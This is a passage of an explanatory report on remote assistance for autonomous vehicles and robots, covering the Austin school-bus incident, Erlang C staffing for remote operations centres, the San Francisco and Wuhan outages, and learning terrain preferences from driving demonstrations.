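Operators and robots can therefore have good reasons to disagree about the same ground. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of research on off-road robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the robot judges terrain from sensors on the spot, while the operator relies on incomplete, delayed feedback and general knowledge. Most existing methods assess only whether the robot can cross. Feng and colleagues propose also assessing whether the robot and its operator agree that it can, a property they call tele-traversability.

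They propose several measures of this. One compares the levels of risk at which the person and the robot would refuse to cross:

alignment = 1 − (difference between the two thresholds ÷ the range of possible thresholds)

with a minimum of zero. Suppose risk runs from 0 to 1, the operator accepts anything up to 0.6 and the robot anything up to 0.4. The alignment is then 0.8. That sounds high, but the two will disagree about every patch of ground between 0.4 and 0.6, which is probably where the robot will call for help.

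The measure is also limited because a robot and an operator can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the mud. Feng and colleagues recognise that too much agreement can be a sign of poor collaboration. They report no experiment of their own, so it is still unknown whether better alignment would prevent accidents.

In safeguarded teleoperation, the robot checks each command and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. This can prevent an accident when the operator can't see a drop. But some systems misclassify passable bushes as obstacles because of their height, so the robot may block a safe command. If it gives no reason, the operator may come to distrust the blocks and override correct ones. The robot should at least show which patch of ground triggered the block and whether the problem is slope, softness or an obstacle.

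Operators also miss what happened before they connected. An operator joining the Waymo car just before the hand-signal crash of May 2026 would have seen an intersection that looked clear, but a replay of the previous 15 seconds would have shown the officer. Because watching a replay takes time, the station might offer one automatically only when the vehicle has recently detected police, a siren or a collision.

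### The school bus in Austin

On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The road had two lanes each way and no central divider. The bus was in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

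An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle then passed in the lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

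Up to that point, the car's software had correctly stopped, identified the right question and requested help. The car would have obeyed the law if it had kept waiting, but the remote agent's response caused it to commit a violation.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's answer. The senator's office suggested that a slow connection may have delivered outdated information. An ordinary delay is unlikely to be the cause, because the agent was in one of Waymo's faster centres and the stop arms stayed out throughout. A frozen or blurred image, or the sight of other drivers going past, could have misled the agent. The prompt also combined two questions, so "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

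The five other drivers who passed the bus show that people at the scene make this mistake too. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that it outperforms human drivers around school buses. That may be true on average, but it does little to defend this exchange, in which the car was already doing the right thing. The case falls between a December 2025 recall of 3,067 Waymo cars over school buses and the wider federal query into 2,895 cars that Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November.

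### Can software reject dangerous advice?

All seven companies assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The school-bus case shows that the software does not always do so, and where this safeguard is likely to fail.

According to Waymo's letter, the company's software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions "based on real-time conditions". The software can check a path fairly easily, as when a Waymo car held back for a cyclist. In Austin, however, the agent supplied a fact, which the software had requested because it could not determine it confidently. The lane past the bus was clear, so a collision check would have found no problem. Passing was dangerous because children might cross, and illegal because the signals were active, but the agent had reported that they were not.

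Zoox's assurance has the same weakness. Its letter says that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but software can check guidance only against its own estimate of reality. The check is therefore least reliable when the vehicle most needs an answer. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that supplying a fact such as the colour of a traffic light is itself part of driving. The legal question is harder, but the safety argument seems right, because a wrong answer that the car acts on can be as dangerous as a steering error.

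The software's veto may still stop many bad suggestions, and Motional reports no crash or near miss in which its remote staff played a part. But the companies have not published how often their software rejects advice, or how often it should have. A developer could test this by deliberately giving the software wrong answers in simulation and on a closed course, such as answering "No" when the vehicle sends a question about whether a bus has its stop arms out and it does.

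The easiest fix would be to split the car's prompt into two questions, one on whether the vehicle is a school bus and one on whether its lights are flashing or its arms are out. The agent could also answer "cannot tell", and the car would then stay put. This would add a few seconds to each call.

A second agent could confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But if half of the mistakes came from a blurred picture or a confusing prompt that both agents saw, both would be wrong at least once in 200. The second opinion would then at most halve the errors, while doubling the work on those calls.

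The software could also give its own evidence more weight. If it has detected a possible stop arm, a single "No" from the remote operator should not be enough to release the car, which could wait until the arm folds or the bus leaves. Some cars would then block traffic needlessly behind a parked bus or an advertisement with a red sign on it. That delay is acceptable at a school bus, but waiting on a railway crossing would be far too dangerous, so the rule has to depend on where the car has stopped.

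Buses could transmit their status directly, which would help even when the cameras and the agent were both wrong. Someone would have to install and maintain a transmitter on every bus, and the car could not assume that a bus's signals were off just because it received no transmission. Austin's school district made a simpler request, asking Waymo to stop operating while the district's school buses were running. According to the district, Waymo refused. A pause would have worked immediately, but it would have suspended service at busy times of day.

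### Rarer and harder cases

Better software changes operators' work as well as reducing it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. Those tend to be the difficult ones, and people have had less practice when they arise.

Something like this seems to be happening in robotaxis. Waymo says that improvements to its software have materially reduced requests for help per mile. At Motional, unusual static obstacles are no longer the main reason for calls. Those calls were probably among the easier ones, and agents could learn from them how the cars behave and how the tools work.

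Agents can lack practice with some kinds of scene even if a company employs fewer of them as calls decline, so that each may handle as many calls per shift as before. Practice with one kind of scene does not prepare an agent for every other kind. If a scene occurs 100 times a year across a fleet and 300 agents share the calls, each agent will see it about once every three years.

Remote driving is the skill most at risk. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), which analysed driving data from Las Vegas, found that remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. In *Learning from Disengagements*, less experienced remote drivers had 34 of the 41 near-departures from the lane, although they may also have done more of the driving. Tesla's operators drive remotely only as a last resort. If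 a Waymo agent ever needs the tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, they may well be using it for real for the first time, probably beside heavy traffic.

Lim and colleagues found that driving experience helped when delays were short but made no difference once the delay was long enough for people to lose control. Even experienced drivers therefore need a good link or a low speed limit.

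Regular drills are the obvious remedy. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months and trains them on replays of recorded events. For remote driving, six months is a long gap if agents do no real driving in between, and shorter, more frequent sessions would probably preserve the skill better. These sessions would take agents away from live calls, so the company would need more staff per call even as its cars improved. Replays also cover only problems the fleet has already met, so the drills should include invented problems, such as a frozen picture, a misleading prompt or a vehicle that rejects a correct instruction.

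## Staffing a remote operations centre

A remote centre needs more operators than its average workload suggests, because calls come unevenly and a vehicle may be waiting in a bad place. Telephone companies faced the same problem about a century ago, and their formula, Erlang C, is still the standard starting point for estimating staffing. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies it to remote operators of automated vehicles.

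### From calls to operators

The first quantity to work out is the load, which is the average number of operators busy at any moment:

A = V × r × h

- A is the load.
- V is the number of vehicles in service.
- r is the number of calls each vehicle makes per hour. A more sensitive trigger raises it.
- h is the average handling time of a call, in hours.

If N operators are on duty, the probability P that a call has to wait is

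P = D ÷ (S + D)

D = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + A^(N−1) ÷ (N−1)!

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. S adds up the relative weights of all the situations in which at least one operator is free, and D is the combined weight of those in which everyone is busy. The mean wait, counting calls that get an immediate answer as zero, is

mean wait = P × h ÷ (N − A)

A hypothetical fleet of 300 vehicles, each calling once every two hours, generates 150 calls an hour. If each call takes one minute, an average of 2.5 operators are busy. With five on duty, about 13% of calls wait, and the mean wait across all calls is 3 seconds.

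| Calls per hour | Operators | Load | Calls that wait | Mean wait | Calls that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 2.5 | 13% | 3 s | Under 0.1% |
| 270 | 5 | 4.5 | 76% | 91.5 s | 28% |
| 300 | 5 | 5.0 | Nearly all, before long | No steady state | No steady state |
| 300 | 8 | 5.0 | 17% | 3 s | Under 0.1% |

With five operators at the normal load, each is idle half the time. That spare time is needed for surges in calls, though a manager may see it as waste. Even with it, an 80% rise in calls makes the mean wait about 30 times as long. If calls double, the operators have to be busy every second just to keep up, and the backlog tends to grow for as long as calls stay at that level. In practice, the backlog eventually stops growing because a waiting vehicle doesn't call again, but by then much of the fleet may be standing in the street.

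Handling time affects the load as much as the call rate does. If better software halves the number of calls but the remaining ones take twice as long, the load does not change. The share of calls that wait stays at 13%, but the mean wait doubles to 6 seconds because each busy operator takes longer to become free. A fleet whose calls become much rarer but harder could therefore still need as many operators.

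Remote driving takes much longer than advice, so it needs far more people. Suppose ten robots are working after a hurricane, and each needs 15 minutes of remote driving every two hours. Together they need 75 minutes of driving every hour, so one operator can never keep up. With two operators, the mean wait is nearly ten minutes, and with three it falls to about 80 seconds. The saving in staff is smaller still when people drive whole trips remotely. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated 125 remote drivers replacing 250 truck drivers, and the work took 598 minutes instead of 560. Fewer drivers were needed because a remote driver could switch to another truck in the gaps between trips.

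### Why bigger fleets look more efficient

Larger centres need proportionally fewer spare staff, because random peaks in calls from one group of vehicles tend to coincide with lulls in another. In the invented example, 300 vehicles need 5 operators for a mean wait of 3 seconds, and 3,000 vehicles need only 30. The number of vehicles per operator rises from 60 to 100, although each vehicle calls as often as before. A rising ratio is therefore evidence of better software only after allowing for the size of the centre.

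N is the number of people at their desks, which is smaller than the number on the payroll. According to May Mobility's letter to the senator, most of its agents work from 9:45 AM to 6 PM and are active for 6 hours and 55 minutes of that. With those hours, keeping five desks occupied throughout a shift takes six people, and keeping them occupied around the clock takes about 25 people working five days a week, not allowing for holidays, sickness and training.

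### When calls are not independent

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive at a steady average rate and that one vehicle's call makes no other call more likely. These assumptions are reasonable on an ordinary day, when one car needs help with a double-parked lorry and another, across town, with a burst water main. They fail when one cause affects many vehicles, which is also when delay does the most harm.

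Suppose 100 of the 300 vehicles call in the same minute, while ordinary calls continue:

time to clear the backlog = B × h ÷ (N − A)

In one example, a batch of vehicles calls at once, and five operators with a load of 2.5 take 40 minutes to clear the backlog. Clearing it in two minutes would take 53 operators. Pooling doesn't help much, because a fleet ten times as large could have a batch ten times as large. A power cut can be worse than one batch, since a car that gets an answer at one dark traffic light may ask again at the next.

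In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled staffing for a remote centre where requests arrive in large batches. In their setting, a single vehicle asks for help early, software simulates several situations it might soon face, and a pool of people responds to them all in parallel. The mathematics also covers many vehicles calling together. They show that with very large batches the queue behaves like a reservoir that rises suddenly in a storm and then drains at a limited rate. Anyone building a centre therefore has to plan for the largest plausible batch as well as the average flow. Even with batches, they found remote centres substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

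A workforce large enough for routine calls can be far too small for an emergency. Goodall estimates that 19,072 operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States if software drove every vehicle and each needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any given moment, so an emergency that stopped them all would overwhelm the entire national workforce. The 397 hours come from Waymo's 2018 record of disengagements in California, which is a poor guide to how often driverless cars call for help today. The comparison would hold even if calls were several times less frequent, because the number of routine calls doesn't determine how many vehicles one event can stop.

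### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also request confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Cars resolve most other requests themselves before an agent replies, which reduces the centre's workload in a way that the Erlang C staffing formula doesn't account for. The centre lost this reduction when it needed it, because the cars requesting confirmation at dark signals had to wait for an agent.

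The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their normal volume, and answers slowed. In The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain attributes the surge to the scale of the outage as it continued into the evening. Some cars waited at dark junctions for confirmation. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

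Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Neither number measures the failure of remote assistance well. Some of the stops were not at dark signals, and Waymo attributes some to congestion or other drivers' behaviour. Waymo also did not publish how long the stops lasted, so a car that drove on by itself could have been stopped for two minutes or fifty. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, and the cars involved averaged nearly two stops each.

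The cars did get through most junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also explains that the confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. So the same rule that was sensible for a small fleet became a hazard as the fleet grew.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 PM and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. The city warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of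 the power cut.

The outage also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to it, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for the slow hotline answers too. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline in June 2025, when they had to call five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

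Waymo made several changes:

- An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.
- The company revised its response to power cuts and its staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March, its representative could not say how many people it had added.

The city's emergency and fire departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing.

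Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, since the cars followed their rules and the centre could not keep up. But the rule that made the cars wait was part of their software, and changing it is probably Waymo's most effective fix.

### Wuhan, and a shortage of a different kind

More remote operators might not have helped much when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. In Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), one passenger describes a message on the screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. According to a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), an agent answered the SOS button after about ten seconds, blamed a network fault and suggested getting out. That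 passenger reached the remote centre quickly, but the company evidently had too few staff nearby who could get to the cars.

ifeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. Baidu had not published a cause by early September, when the service was running again in only some outer districts. If the commentary is right, no number of remote agents could have released the cars. The same article reports that a draft Chinese national standard would require a vehicle's own system to cope when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

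A builder should plan separately for remote agents, the emergency hotline and recovery crews. Crews have by far the longest handling time because they have to travel. A car that an agent could release in seconds may take a crew half an hour, so even a few failures can occupy every crew. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 manual retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks during the San Francisco blackout. It also knew of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city counted at least four incidents in which responders moved an automated vehicle.

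### Reading Waymo's figures

On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and that its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles a week. Seventy agents over the 168 hours of a week make 11,760 agent-hours, so the fleet drove roughly 340 miles per agent-hour.

Waymo's figures measure staffing and cannot be converted into a rate of calls, because agents spend some of their time waiting and the figures do not show how much. If agents are busy half the time and a request takes 30 seconds, each agent handles 60 requests an hour, or about one for every 6 miles the fleet drives. If they are busy 5% of the time and a request takes five minutes, the rate is about one every 570 miles. These examples are invented, but they fit Waymo's figures equally well. The 70 agents also include the team that handles collisions and police, and agents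 do jobs unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a car is clean.

Miles per agent-hour could therefore rise because the cars call less often, the calls get shorter or the company cuts its spare staff. Cutting spare staff would improve the figure but could leave too few agents to handle the calls in the next power cut. Waymo reports a fall in requests per mile, which would be a real improvement, but like the other companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, it gives no numbers.

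The fleet had since grown to roughly 4,000 cars by October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which also relayed a report that Waymo wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Far fewer might be enough on an ordinary day, because a larger pool is more efficient and calls may fall further. But if the cars were spread among cities in the same proportions as in December 2025, a repeat of the San Francisco outage could involve several thousand of them.

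Fewer figures are available for other fleets. GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US)* reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai went from one remote support worker per 20 vehicles to one per 30 in a year. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators used to require roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. These ratios are hard to compare with each other or with Waymo's one to 43, because a company can count its whole fleet or only the cars on the road, and every operator it employs or only those on shift. A legal minimum may also require more operators than the vehicles need, so loosening it can change the ratio without any change in the vehicles.

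### Preparing for the surge

Spare staff are the simplest protection, and they work well against moderate surges. In the invented example, three extra operators can absorb a doubling of calls. Operators can use quiet periods to get the practice they need for rarer cases, and break off when calls pick up. Waymo can also move work between its four centres, and Zoox, according to its letter, monitors how busy its staff are in real time and calls in more when necessary. But staff on call take time to reach a desk, and no company will pay to keep ten times its usual number on duty for a power cut that may come once every few years.

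A centre can use priority rules to decide which calls wait. Erlang C assumes that operators answer calls in the order they arrive. If one call in ten were urgent and went to the front of the queue, urgent calls at the 80% higher load would wait about 10 seconds on average, and the others about 100 seconds instead of 91.5. The extra delay for the others is well worth accepting if the urgent car is blocking an ambulance. Cars on railway crossings or in fast lanes should also go first, and those already parked at the kerb last.

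It is hard to tell which car is urgent. A car may not detect that an ambulance is stuck two vehicles behind it, and on 20 December the people who did know were on hold. A dispatcher's report should therefore move that car's request directly to the front of the agents' queue. The order also matters when cars block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have had to move first. A system that handles every request separately may send a car good advice that it cannot follow because another car is in its way.

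When many cars need help with the same problem, the centre can also send one answer to a whole area. Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo can alert its fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Of these measures, only this one removes most of the work, and it becomes more effective as more cars are affected.

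If every car in an area gets the same answer, one mistake can affect them all. During the power outage, police directed traffic at some junctions, where a car that applied the four-way-stop rule could have driven against an officer's signal. The area-wide answer should be a fact, such as "the power is out here", and each car should still check its own junction for officers, pedestrians and cross-traffic. The answer needs a boundary and an expiry time, since power returns street by street. It also has to reach the cars before a failing mobile network cuts them off.

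Finally, a company can limit the number of vehicles on the road. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its staff are too busy. A limit works best when imposed early, because a car that has stopped taking passengers still has to drive back to its depot through the same junctions, where the signals are out. Waymo had detected dark signals by noon on 20 December, and at about 3 PM it began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. It suspended service almost three hours later, by which time requests for help were already queuing. A limit triggered by the number of cars in a blacked-out area would have taken effect sooner than one triggered by slow responses from operators.

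The same arithmetic can set the limit in advance:

largest manageable batch = (N − A) × acceptable wait ÷ h

If half of Waymo's 70 agents were free and each question about a dark traffic signal took 30 seconds, they could clear 140 cars in two minutes, about a sixth of the number that operated in the San Francisco outage area. The real figures may be quite different, but a company knows its own and can repeat the calculation whenever it adds cars. San Francisco has asked regulators to require something similar, emergency plans that companies update as their fleets and service areas grow.

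## Learning terrain preferences from a few demonstrations

A remote centre's workload depends partly on how often its vehicles call for help, so vehicles that learn from the help they get could eventually need a smaller staff. Rogers's claim about the Next Generation Combat Vehicle rested on a method of this kind, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Wigness and colleagues presented it at a robotics conference in May 2018 and extended it in 2022 with danger zones and a way to learn during operation. The robot learns only which ground a driver prefers, because its planning and control software already handles the steering.

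### Scoring the ground

The robot keeps a separate grid map of the ground for each feature, such as road, grass or obstacles. A cell in the road map contains 1 if the ground there is road and 0 if it isn't. To fill in the terrain maps, the software finds the camera pixels that fall inside each cell and gives the cell their most common label. A close view covers the cell with more pixels, so it counts for more than a distant one.

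These maps show only what is under the wheels, but a driver who keeps to the edge of a road also cares about what is beside the vehicle. Wigness and colleagues therefore added blurred copies of each map, in which the 1s spread into the surrounding cells and fade with distance. In the blurred grass map, a road cell's value is high beside the verge and near zero in the middle of a wide road. The standard set the team later adopted has four features (obstacle, road, grass and places to avoid) and four blurred copies of each, or about 20 numbers per cell.

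The reward of a cell is a weighted sum of those numbers, where each f is a feature value and each w is its weight:

reward of a cell = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The reward of a path is the sum over its cells. That equals the weights multiplied by the path's feature counts F, which are the totals of each feature along the way:

reward of a path = w · F(path)

The robot learns only the weights from a demonstration. The same 20 or so weights apply wherever the software can build the maps, so a few demonstrations may be enough.

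### Deriving the update

Many sets of weights can explain one demonstration. If every weight is zero, for instance, all paths tie for best, including the demonstrated one. In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them. Their model treats the driver as picking paths at random, with better paths exponentially more likely:

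P(path) = exp(w · F(path)) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of exp(w · F) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the distributions whose average feature counts match the demonstrations, this one makes the fewest further assumptions. It also allows for an imperfect driver, because it gives a slightly worse path a lower probability rather than ruling it out.

Learning then means finding the weights that make the demonstrated path as probable as possible. The logarithm is easier to work with:

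log P(demonstrated path) = w · F(demonstrated path) − log Z

To improve a weight, the software needs to know how this quantity changes as the weight changes. For the first term, the rate of change is the demonstrated count of that feature. For log Z, it is

(1 ÷ Z) × sum of F(path) × exp(w · F(path)) = sum of P(path) × F(path)

which is the count the model expects on average. Subtracting one from the other gives the whole learning rule:

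change in weights = step size × (demonstrated counts − expected counts)

If the driver used more road than the model predicted, the weight for road goes up. The weights stop changing once the predicted counts match the driver's. The quantity being maximized has no lower peaks where the software could stop too early, so repeated small steps lead to the best weights.

A real grid has far too many paths to list, so the software uses the model to predict how often the robot will enter each cell, then multiplies these frequencies by the cells' features to get the expected counts.

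### Two paths, one step

Suppose the robot can take only two paths, and the operator demonstrates path A. In this example, an edge cell is a road cell next to grass.

| Path | Road | Grass | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 |

All the weights start at zero, so each path has a probability of 50%. Averaging the two rows gives expected counts of 7 road, 3 grass and 5 edge. Subtracting these from A's counts gives 3, −3 and 3. With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are 0.03 for road, −0.03 for grass and 0.03 for edge.

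reward of A = 10 × 0.03 + 8 × 0.03 = 0.54

reward of B = 4 × 0.03 − 6 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.03 = 0

P(A) = exp(0.54) ÷ (exp(0.54) + exp(0)) ≈ 63%

A second step raises the probability to about 72%. The gain is smaller because the model now expects something closer to A.

All three weights have changed by the same amount because A differs from B by six cells on every feature. From this one drive, the software can't determine whether the operator likes road, dislikes grass or likes the edge. A drive along the edge of a road with plenty of room in the middle would raise the edge weight without changing the other two. Demonstrations in varied places are therefore more useful than repeats of the same one.

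### The Army field tests

Wigness and colleagues taught their Husky robot three behaviours. At each test site, they averaged the distance from each point on the robot's path to the nearest point on the path a person drove. They did the same for a conventional planner that accounted for obstacles but not terrain. The last two columns below give the lowest and highest site averages.

| Behaviour | Demonstrations | Test sites | Learned planner | Terrain-blind planner |
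|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the road edge | 6 | 9 | 1.1–4.2 m | 1.5–5.9 m |
| Travel covertly | 4 | 1 | 1.4 m | 5.2 m |
| Avoid danger zones | 12 | 3 | 0.8–1.7 m | 1.0–1.7 m |

For the first behaviour, the robot had to stay on the road but close to the grass, out of the way of larger vehicles. The six demonstrations came from a paved junction in a grassy, wooded area, and the nine test sites were in a mock village with gravel and dirt roads. The learned planner was closer to the human path on average than the terrain-blind planner at eight of the nine sites. Across all nine, its mean distance from the human path was about 2.5 metres, compared with 3.5 for the terrain-blind planner.

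At the remaining site the learned planner did worse than the terrain-blind one, at 4.2 metres against 3.2. According to the article's text, the terrain-blind planner also had the better median there, but in the article's table the learned planner is slightly ahead, at 3.60 metres against 3.70. The robot left the road at this site, which Wigness and colleagues attribute to the road being narrow with little grass beside it. That fits the way the reward works, because a robot that has learned to value being near grass has less reason to stay on a road without much of it.

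These results are encouraging, but some of the differences are small compared with the error in the robot's satellite receiver, which was sometimes off by 2 or 3 metres near buildings. The team corrected each path to a surveyed starting point, which removes a constant error but not one that drifts during the run. Three of the nine sites also had only one or two trials. A person drove each route before the planners did, which filled in the map. A robot arriving somewhere new would have to plan with much less information.

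The covert behaviour is the better evidence of how quickly the robot can be retrained. In the last few hours of the field trials, the team collected four demonstrations that kept close to buildings and away from open ground, retrained the weights and tested the robot. Much of the gap between 1.4 and 5.2 metres exists because the terrain-blind planner was not set up to stay hidden, so the 1.4-metre result is more informative than the comparison.

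"Covert" also describes the operator's intention better than what the robot learned. No map recorded who might be watching or from where, so the robot could learn only to stay near structures, and it would follow a wall even in full view of the sniper in Rogers's example.

For the third behaviour, the team marked circles with a radius of 2 to 3 metres on the map, mostly across the road, to represent suspected explosives. The robot had to follow the road edge but leave it to get around a circle. Wigness and colleagues found that this combination needed more demonstrations than the simpler behaviours.

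The two planners' scores are nearly equal at one of these sites, 1.68 metres against 1.70, but average distance is a poor measure of this task. A robot that safely passes a circle on the opposite side from the human driver scores badly, while one that clips the circle may score well. In the plotted runs, the learned planner went around the circles and the terrain-blind planner drove into one. A repeat of the test should count entries into forbidden areas.

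### Learning during operation

In the 2022 version, a person can correct the robot mid-task with an Xbox joystick. Holding one trigger overrides the autonomy, and holding both also records the drive as a demonstration. This distinction is worth copying because a person sometimes has to steer a robot away from a wall without wanting it to learn from the manoeuvre.

When the person lets go, the software retrains the weights, starting from their current values and using all the demonstrations so far, including the new one. Retraining takes at most 30 seconds, and the robot then continues with the new weights. Only the terrain weights change, whereas other methods use such takeovers to train the driving policy itself.

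Wigness and colleagues tried this in one scenario, starting from random weights. After three demonstrations of driving along a road edge, the robot drove into the grass. After a fourth, it followed the edge correctly. The earlier failure may reflect the ambiguity in the worked example, since driving along a road edge is evidence of a preference for being near grass as well as for being on the road.

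The team then added danger zones to the map. The robot planned a path straight through one, as it should have, because no demonstration had yet given the new feature a meaningful weight. After two more demonstrations, the robot planned around the zones.

The robot learned two behaviours from six short drives, which is impressively few. But the team tested only one scenario and judged it by looking at the paths. The result supports Rogers's claim that a robot can learn from a stretch of teleoperation. The team did not measure how much teleoperation the robot needed before and after, or whether the need fell over days of work, so it remains unknown whether an operator would spend less time driving.

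Retraining on every earlier demonstration could also become a problem. It was harmless with the danger zones because the older drives contained none, so they couldn't conflict with the new demonstrations. But a flood changes the values of existing terrain types, so older demonstrations can conflict with new ones. Suppose six old demonstrations favour path A, the flood makes A dangerous, and a soldier demonstrates B once. The weights that best fit all seven drives give A a probability of six in seven, so the robot still takes A. The soldier would have to demonstrate B more than six times to change the robot's choice.

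The software could give old demonstrations less weight once conditions change, or keep separate weights for wet ground. Either way, a person or the software has to detect the change. The old demonstrations will be useful again when the water goes down, so the software should set them aside rather than delete them.

### Conditions missing from the maps

The method's main limit is that it can't learn a preference between terrains that the classifier labels the same, because it updates the weights using only the difference between demonstrated and expected cell counts. Suppose paths A and B both lie entirely on the road, with 10 road cells and 8 edge cells each, but B crosses mud that the classifier labels as road. If the operator demonstrates A, the expected counts equal the demonstrated ones, so the weights don't change. The probability of A stays at 50% no matter how many times the operator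 demonstrates it.

If the software had a mud map showing six muddy cells on B, the difference for mud would be −3. One step would then give mud a weight of −0.03 and raise the probability of A to about 54%. The operator's drive is the same in both cases, but it is useful only when the map contains what the operator was avoiding.

In the danger-zone tests, people supplied that map. The robot learned how to respond to the zones but could not find them itself. On the hurricane street, somebody would similarly have to mark the mud by hand or retrain the classifier to recognise it. The team had separately worked on faster ways to label pictures for retraining, but labelling is a different job from driving the robot around a puddle, and an operator in the field may not have time for it.

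The weighted sum also can't penalize steep grass by more than its penalties for grass and slope combined, unless someone adds a map of steep grass. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn such combinations. Wigness and colleagues knew of this work but kept the weighted sum because more flexible methods need more demonstrations.

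Some planners still use fixed lists of terrain types. In *Learning Autonomy*, Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on about five minutes of human driving, in which the driver preferred mud to rock and rock to water. The planner then made the preferred choice in all seven test scenarios, including terrain combinations it had not met in training. But the tests took place in a simulator that supplied the terrain labels, and there were only four: mud, rock, water and non-traversable. This left the planner little to learn, which is partly why five minutes of driving was enough.

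### Features without names

In their conclusion, Wigness and colleagues planned to remove the list of terrain types and learn only from driving. Several newer systems come close to this by using a vision foundation model, a large network that other developers have already trained on huge collections of images. It converts each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and patches that look alike get similar lists. Mud and dry road can therefore get different lists even if nobody has labeled mud for the robot.

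*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) combines such features with the maximum-entropy idea. The vehicle builds a three-dimensional map from its camera and laser scanner, and a neural network uses the map to assign each cell a cost and a maximum speed. The training rule closely resembles the one in the worked example. It compares the cells an expert driver entered with those the planner would have entered, then adjusts the network to lower the cost of the expert's cells and raise the cost of the planner's.

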